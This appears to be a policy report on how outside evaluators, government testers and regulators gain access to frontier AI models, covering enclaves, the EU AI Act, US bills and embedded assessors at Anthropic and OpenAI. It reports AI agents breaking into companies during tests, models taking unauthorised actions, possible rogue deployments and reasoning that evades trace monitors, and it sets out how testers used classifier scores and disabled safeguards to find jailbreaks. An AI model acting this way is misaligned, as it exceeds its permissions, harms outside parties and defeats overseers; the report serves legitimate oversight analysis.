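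2. The developer's computer loads the program into an enclave. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single line, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. Specialists call this step attestation.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in her encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
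5. The program runs and releases the scores.

The evaluator tests the model without ever holding its weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass the tests because it never sees them. This arrangement would be particularly useful for tests about biological weapons, whose questions may be dangerous to share.

Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program is free of mistakes or that the developer supplied the right weights. The enclave can also fingerprint the weights, but the evaluator still has to know that the public service uses weights with the same fingerprint. The developer could prove this by running the public service in enclaves as well, which would be a much bigger undertaking. Otherwise, the evaluator can only compare the enclave model's answers with the public model's answers to the same prompts.

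Both sides also have to trust the chip. Midnight Blue extracted the TETRA ciphers from a protected area in a radio's processor by measuring how long decryption took, and enclaves can have similar weaknesses. An attacker with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it, and here the machine would be in the developer's building.

Charnock and colleagues mention two practical limits. All parties must be online at the same time (a point taken from Trask and colleagues, 2024), and privacy tools of this type probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. An enclave suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended research, where the evaluator changes her code after every result and both sides would have to approve each new version.

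An enclave would not have prevented the July incidents, because it keeps secrets from people and does not restrict a model's internet access. Claude reached those companies through an open internet connection, which a sealed network would have blocked with or without an enclave.

### RUSI's matrix and recommendations

Hurel and colleagues want developers to match their safeguards to the type of access instead of restricting all access equally. They consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Some of their ratings are as follows:

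| Access | Theft of the model | Working out how to rebuild it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing model internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |

They call the ratings indicative, and two features of the matrix make the risks look greater than they are. First, it doesn't subtract the risk that already exists. It rates sending prompts "high" for bypassing safeguards, but every paying customer can already send prompts, so one more evaluator adds little risk. Second, it puts reading weights and reading activations in the same row, even though someone who can download the weights can steal the model and the evaluator who received ten percentages cannot. Changing a model's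 internals is also much less dangerous if the evaluator works on a separate copy that no customer will use.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers, evaluators and governments agree on what the levels of access mean, and suggest AL1 to AL3 as a starting point. Their AL3 includes the weights, which Charnock and colleagues' AL3 does not require, so the two definitions need to be reconciled. Hurel and colleagues also want common standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, with evaluators asking only for what a particular test needs. Finally, they want companies to share information about security incidents and use it to correct the matrix.

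The paper's list of safeguards is more concrete and includes logins that expire automatically, for work on weights, enclaves or environments that let nothing out, and a compulsory security check of the evaluator before access begins. That check would be worthwhile, though METR's certificate did not prevent the theft of its key. The paper makes developers responsible for all the technical measures, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly everything else. It also suggests legal protection for good-faith research, which would give evaluators something in return for the extra duties.

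Hurel and colleagues' May 2026 paper concentrated on attacks and mistakes by people and left aside harm from a model's own behaviour. By then Claude had already broken into real companies during tests, though nobody knew it yet. Their list includes secure environments for handling data, but no requirement to check that a model under test cannot reach the internet.

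## Government testers: access by agreement and by law

Two government bodies have tested closed models with far more access than a customer gets: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what they had shown these testers and what the testers had found.

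Both companies took part voluntarily, and a year later AISI began to miss out on new models. European Union law now gives the European Commission the power to demand access, and some American lawmakers want their government to have the same power.

### What the testers received

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and CAISI looked for ordinary security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes the same materials to test its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks.

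| | AISI at OpenAI | CAISI at OpenAI | Both institutes at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products tested | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent | Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Safeguards-off model | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Early versions | Prototypes of the safeguards | The product before release | Several early versions of the classifiers |
| Documents | Internal rules on biological misuse, details of the safeguard design | None reported | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, detailed content rules |
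| View inside the safeguards | Reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations | None reported | Classifier scores |
| Switches | Some safeguards off, account bans off | None reported | Settings from no protection to full protection |

Neither company mentions sharing weights, activations or gradients. This was grey-box access with a good deal of documentation.

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and says this access helped the evaluations.

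Classifier scores help testers see which failed attempts came closest to getting past a filter. Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores above 0.80, and a tester's first attempt scores 0.99 and her second 0.91. If she can see the scores, she knows the second wording was an improvement and can build on it, whereas an outsider would see only two refusals. A monitor's reasoning trace is even more informative because it may contain the reason for the alarm.

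Switching off safeguards also saves time because a tester can then attack them one at a time. If three independent safeguards each miss 5% of attacks, only about one attack in 8,000 (0.05³) gets past all of them, but beating each one separately takes about 20 attempts. The saving is smaller in practice because real safeguards tend to miss some of the same attacks, and the tester still has to combine what she has learned into one attack, but she has a much better idea of where to start.

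This kind of testing can also exaggerate the danger, since criminals would have no scores to guide them and could lose their accounts while trying. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found some failures that attackers without its access would have had much more trouble finding. The risk from such flaws therefore needs careful estimating, but they are still worth fixing.

### What they found and how fast the companies fixed it

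CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day.

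AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to product changes, and others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its rules or to train its classifiers further. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. OpenAI doesn't say how long the fixes took or how many weaknesses it fixed completely.

By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which OpenAI expects would get a real attacker banned. But an attacker who spreads experiments over many accounts, as the copiers of Claude allegedly did, may not set off enough alarms on any one account to get it banned.

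Anthropic lists five kinds of weakness but doesn't say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long the repairs took. In most of the five, the testers disguised a harmful request so that the classifiers failed to recognise it. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking the example it had received. The institutes could check the repair themselves because Anthropic kept giving them new versions.

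Most of these details come from the companies, which had an incentive to describe the partnership as successful. NIST (2025) confirmed that the work led to concrete improvements but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. No one had a second team attack the same safeguards with ordinary access for comparison. The accounts show that two capable teams with good access found serious flaws, but not how many they would have found without that access.

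### From London and Washington to Washington first

The American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST said at the time that the institute would give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on their models' safety "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart.

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which suits weapons-related questions but makes the public less likely to see the results.

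On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licences or permits. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not release the document, the tests it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government can't compel companies to follow a voluntary framework, but publishing it would at least let outsiders see whether they do.

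CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become harder to follow. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften its findings, while others hope it will bring the center more influence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

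### When a company declines

Anthropic's first known refusal to give AISI early access to a model came on 1 September 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. It had given access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing a Financial Times report, says British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

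Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, because it can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. But the same was true of Mythos 5, and AISI had tested that. A few weeks before the new release, AISI had also published embarrassing results about Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions recorded in 122 test runs. No evidence connects this report with Anthropic's decision. Still, an institute that depends on a company's goodwill could become more cautious for fear of losing access after its next critical report.

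A second case followed within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new versions of GPT-6 on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies not to give these models to AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Kelly writes that AISI "won't be granted access", which goes further than the report, since the White House apparently asked only for a delay. The request resembles the June order, with Britain among the trusted partners who have to wait. METR, which is American, was able to test Opus 5.5 early.

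For AISI, a delay can be nearly as bad as a refusal. Once a model is public, its testers can use it as customers do, with all the safeguards on and no scores or documents. They can still find flaws, but customers are already exposed to them. The testers did not have even customer access to Mythos 5.1, because it was not on sale in Britain. The nearest substitute was Claude Fable 5.1, which shares the underlying model but blocks the most sensitive work.

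AISI has no power to demand a model, so a company can legally refuse it access. The American testers have no such power either, but their government has other ways to apply pressure. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act instead puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

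Articles 91 and 92 set out how the Commission can find out whether a company complies. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The AI Office, the department of the Commission that supervises these models, may begin with an informal "structured dialogue" about the company's tests and safeguards.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires the company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It has to give its reasons and a deadline.
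3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also start here, without waiting for documents, to investigate a systemic risk.
4. For that evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
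5. If the company refuses access or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The risk of a fine is the biggest practical difference from the arrangements in London and Washington, where companies face no direct financial penalty for refusing access.

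The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They may come from the Act's scientific panel, a group of specialists who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can prompt an investigation by formally warning the AI Office about a model, and can ask the Commission to request information it needs. Neither article gives rights to researchers outside the panel, whereas the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data from large platforms.

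It is open to argument how much access Article 92 allows. It names source code, which is an odd choice because the code that runs a language model reveals little about what the model has learned. The weights and activations matter more, but the article doesn't name them. "Further appropriate technical means" seems wide enough to include the kind of experiment on activations that returns ten percentages. A company could object that such access is disproportionate or unsafe, and a court might have to decide. The Act leaves many practical details, including how experts are selected, to implementing rules that the Commission must adopt.

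Timing is another weakness. The Act applies to companies that put a model on the European market, so the Commission's powers are most useful after release, when AISI's best opportunity would already have passed. Requesting documents, setting a deadline, receiving an inadequate answer and holding a consultation could easily take longer than a frontier model stays current. Neither article requires the Commission to announce its requests, so outsiders may not know when it has used its powers.

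### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Act requires companies to test models with systemic risk, but doesn't require them to bring in outsiders. The requirement to use outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

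Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each new model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The company makes this comparison itself.
- The company has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

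The first exception makes sense for small updates. It is riskier for a model that looks similar on quick benchmarks but has learned something new, because a company would use those benchmarks to justify skipping the outside tests. The second could make it easy for companies to avoid outside testing, because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level, and evaluators must also meet information security requirements.

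The Code calls for access that is adequate to the task and mentions activations, gradients, token scores and reasoning traces as things evaluators might need. Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't specify when each is appropriate. Without such a rule, a company can offer an API key for a week and claim that this is appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues propose levels AL1 to AL3, which would match the depth of access to the size of the change in the model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, but a model with a large jump in abilities would require access to internals.

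The Code is more specific about access after release. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models, including the reasoning traces and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators respect users' data and follow the company's disclosure procedure. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, except that the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. The company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing the findings would increase the risk.

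By contrast, private organisations that test OpenAI's models before release have to submit anything they want to publish and wait for written approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of their agreements, and these excerpts set no deadline for approval. The outputs of an unreleased model and the terms of the agreement count as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, that it offers to pay assessors, and that payment never depends on the results. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports under these terms, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has blocked or delayed others.

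### American bills and the difference between an audit and access

American states have mostly asked companies to describe their safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and say how much they used outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing it. A company can therefore comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

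Two other California bills from 2025 deal with auditors more directly. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would let the state approve private organisations that certify AI developers. Certification would be optional, but it would give developers a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with the state, limit their conflicts of interest, and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

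A federal bill, the American AI Security Act, would go much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it is in committee. It would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

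| Measure | Must outsiders examine the model? | Does it grant access to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | When the Commission decides to | Yes, possibly including internals |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, to a degree that the Code leaves open |
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No, certification is optional | No, the certifying body would have to negotiate it |
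| California AB 1405 | No | No |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, the NSA | Yes, with the details left to regulations |

The word "access" in the federal bill could mean a login or a copy of the weights, and the Commerce Department would have to decide which. The choice of agency also matters. The NSA has the expertise and security clearances that Gottheimer says private testers lack. But it promoted Dual_EC, the random number generator with a possible trapdoor, and because part of its job is to break into foreign systems, it might prefer to keep a useful flaw in a model to itself. CAISI or its successor would be a less awkward choice, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that it should lead federal testing because no state can match the federal government's expertise and access.

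The Californian bills, by contrast, could produce well-regulated auditors who see very little. An auditor who is not allowed to ask for internal test results has to rely on what the company offers, so a clean report would reassure the public more than it should.

### What an audit can claim at each level

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions and which models its own staff use.

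Take a company that claims its filters stop people from getting help with biological weapons. For illustration, an auditor who found no problems might be able to report the following:

| Level | What the auditor could honestly report |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The filters on the version we tested withstood our attacks. We relied on the company's word that customers get the same version. |
| AAL-2 | We also read internal reports and interviewed staff, and the company appears to handle alarms as it claims. |
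| AAL-3 | We checked most of this for ourselves, across all the company's relevant systems. |
| AAL-4 | The company could not have hidden a serious problem from us, even if it had tried. |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor could deliver them if a law required them today.

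The testing that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025 fits AAL-1 best. AISI had more documents than that level might suggest, but it examined particular safeguards rather than the companies as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, for instance when the company releases a new model. By that standard, AISI's findings about the safeguards on GPT-5 are of little use for judging GPT-6.

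Articles 91 and 92 could support an AAL-2 audit, because the Commission can both request internal records and test the model. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to answer truthfully, but only if the Commission has some chance of catching a false answer. An NSA review under the federal bill would be narrower. It would look for dangerous capabilities, so even a thorough review could reveal little about whether the company follows its own safety rules.

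The public could also use these levels to judge private audits. Anthropic, OpenAI and the other signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor at any of the four levels could count as external.

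## Evaluators inside the companies: METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices or systems for weeks or longer and can follow up a doubtful claim by opening the records or asking the engineer responsible, whereas an auditor with only documents and a login sees what the developer decides to send. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. By then METR had spent a year gaining more access to what the two companies know about their own models, though not always on better terms.

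METR had started with very little access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the system card for GPT-4, the safety document OpenAI released with the model. OpenAI wrote that ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, still had to test the final version and fine-tune it itself before anyone could reliably judge the dangers. METR later tested some models informally before release, using free computing credits from the companies, but no formal arrangement guaranteed it access.

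### Ten weeks on Anthropic's sabotage report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on whether two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, might commit sabotage, which it defined as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as weakening safety research or poisoning the training data of future models, and concluded that the risk was very low. Anthropic asked METR to check the argument.

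METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail. A small team received the draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October, about ten weeks later. Anthropic gave the team:

- the report with and without its redactions
- a draft of a parallel review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team
- samples of data from earlier tests of the models' alignment
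- the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that nobody had altered the reasoning traces METR saw. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to show them to employees so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack, and METR could then arrange the interviews privately. METR completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

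The checklist uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep its plans out of the trace, as OpenAI's experiment with the cheating programmer model showed. METR could hardly have found the mistake by prompting the models, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records.

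The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each gap in the public text. METR had read both versions and thought the cuts reasonable. It also told readers which cuts affected its conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, which METR could not verify, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

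METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues with an earlier draft, of which 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained at the end. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning trace would not detect it. METR was also unimpressed by the hidden-objective games as evidence for Anthropic's audits. It was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, could catch behaviours so broad and easy to trigger.

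These arrangements would have offered little protection against a dishonest company. Anthropic chose the documents and answered the checklist, and METR had one interview to check the answers against.

METR's later reviews were not all so favourable. In March METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again after reading the unredacted text. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automating AI research, and said the report did "not adequately support its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, neither Anthropic's claims nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

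### Four companies at once

In early 2026 METR tried setting the questions for an assessment itself, rather than reviewing a company's own report and answering the questions the company had chosen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It examines whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing or permitting it.

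The pilot had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

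METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement over arrangements that had required it to submit some of its reports for approval. But any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its information. If Meta had withdrawn after reading its private report, the public report would have covered three companies without revealing that Meta had taken part. Readers also cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

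The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR explicitly mentioned these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and acknowledges that this affected the pilot's design and its own judgements, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons is understandable, but it makes the study less useful, because comparison is the main advantage of studying four companies together rather than separately.

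METR did not have this new freedom in its next job for OpenAI. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to raw reasoning traces and a version without safeguards. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the page.

METR has also spent weeks at a time inside both companies trying to get past their systems for monitoring internal AI agents, and found new weaknesses at each.

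### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate on its premises. METR sent two people and worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, which sent one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three first had two days on site and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

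This was very little time for the amount of material. METR reported on 26 August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, reading them would have taken the three researchers about 49 eight-hour days. Even allowing for work done away from OpenAI's offices, they could not have read everything. The researchers wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

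Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote more bluntly on X that the agents' output often missed key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. The investigators had come to find out what AI agents are doing and aiming at when many of them work together, and he admitted that they lacked good ways of understanding this.

An error in an agent's summary is hard to catch if nobody has read the original. Investigators could estimate how common such errors are by reading a random sample of the messages. Three people could read 1,000 messages in less than a day, at a minute each. But that is fewer than 2% of the messages, so the sample would probably miss the one that showed how the attack started.

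The investigation was still a large improvement on reviewing a company's own account of an incident. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR thinks such work requires reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents too.

### Two pledges and an accord

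On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to embed evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The Accord has no legal force, and it commits them to much less than Altman had promised, since an auditor can work with far less access than an employee has.

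The companies and the evaluators then had to settle a dispute over what the evaluators could publish. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to a person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators, the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence that evaluators need. For example, the amount of computing that went into a model would interest a competitor, but METR had needed an estimate of it in 2025 to judge how capable Opus 4 could be.

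On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Another source told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in the negotiations.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

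The last exception, a model's architecture, is the most awkward because it can affect how well anyone can monitor the model. METR's 2025 checklist had asked whether the model did an unusual amount of computation between one visible token and the next, since that could let it reason without leaving a visible record. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review when there is a strong reason. The six evaluators are also cut off from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they are doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the six can't show a puzzling result to a colleague elsewhere at METR.

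METR has the most generous terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. The company has three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may criticise in public.
- In the third, they get employee-like access, with much the same right to publish as in the second.

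Only METR is in the third tier, where Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Readers couldn't tell who was right in such a dispute, but METR could at least say so if a company regularly removed bad news.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's approval over what SecureBio publishes fits poorly with SecureBio's published principles, which state that AI developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. The two are compatible if Anthropic uses its approval only to keep dangerous details out of print, but the reported terms of the first tier don't limit it to that. Anthropic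 has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in which four organisations it calls embedded assessors each have a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs".

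Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had asked for more. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying such questions would have. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

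Transluce, a research lab, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internals during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

The two programmes compare as follows:

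| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six METR employees in the top tier, other organisations with less access | Apollo (six people), METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly on a par with the company's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the task |
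| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Apollo may talk to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
| Internal messaging | Probably among the internal tools | No access to Slack |
| Funding | METR takes no payment, Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no payment, OpenAI supplies computing to Apollo and Transluce |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may criticise | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
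| Right to publish | METR needs no approval, first-tier evaluators do | Apollo will publish two reports, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI gives outsiders narrower access than Anthropic does in nearly every row, though its programme includes more organisations. Goodfire's work on model internals during training may also have more technical depth than anything Anthropic has announced for METR.

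### What an employee can tell an assessor

Apollo's agreement lets it publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for two weeks in August. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report any it finds. If the records are missing or outside its access, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, it can report only that the company declined to confirm something that mattered to Apollo's assessment, without saying what it was.

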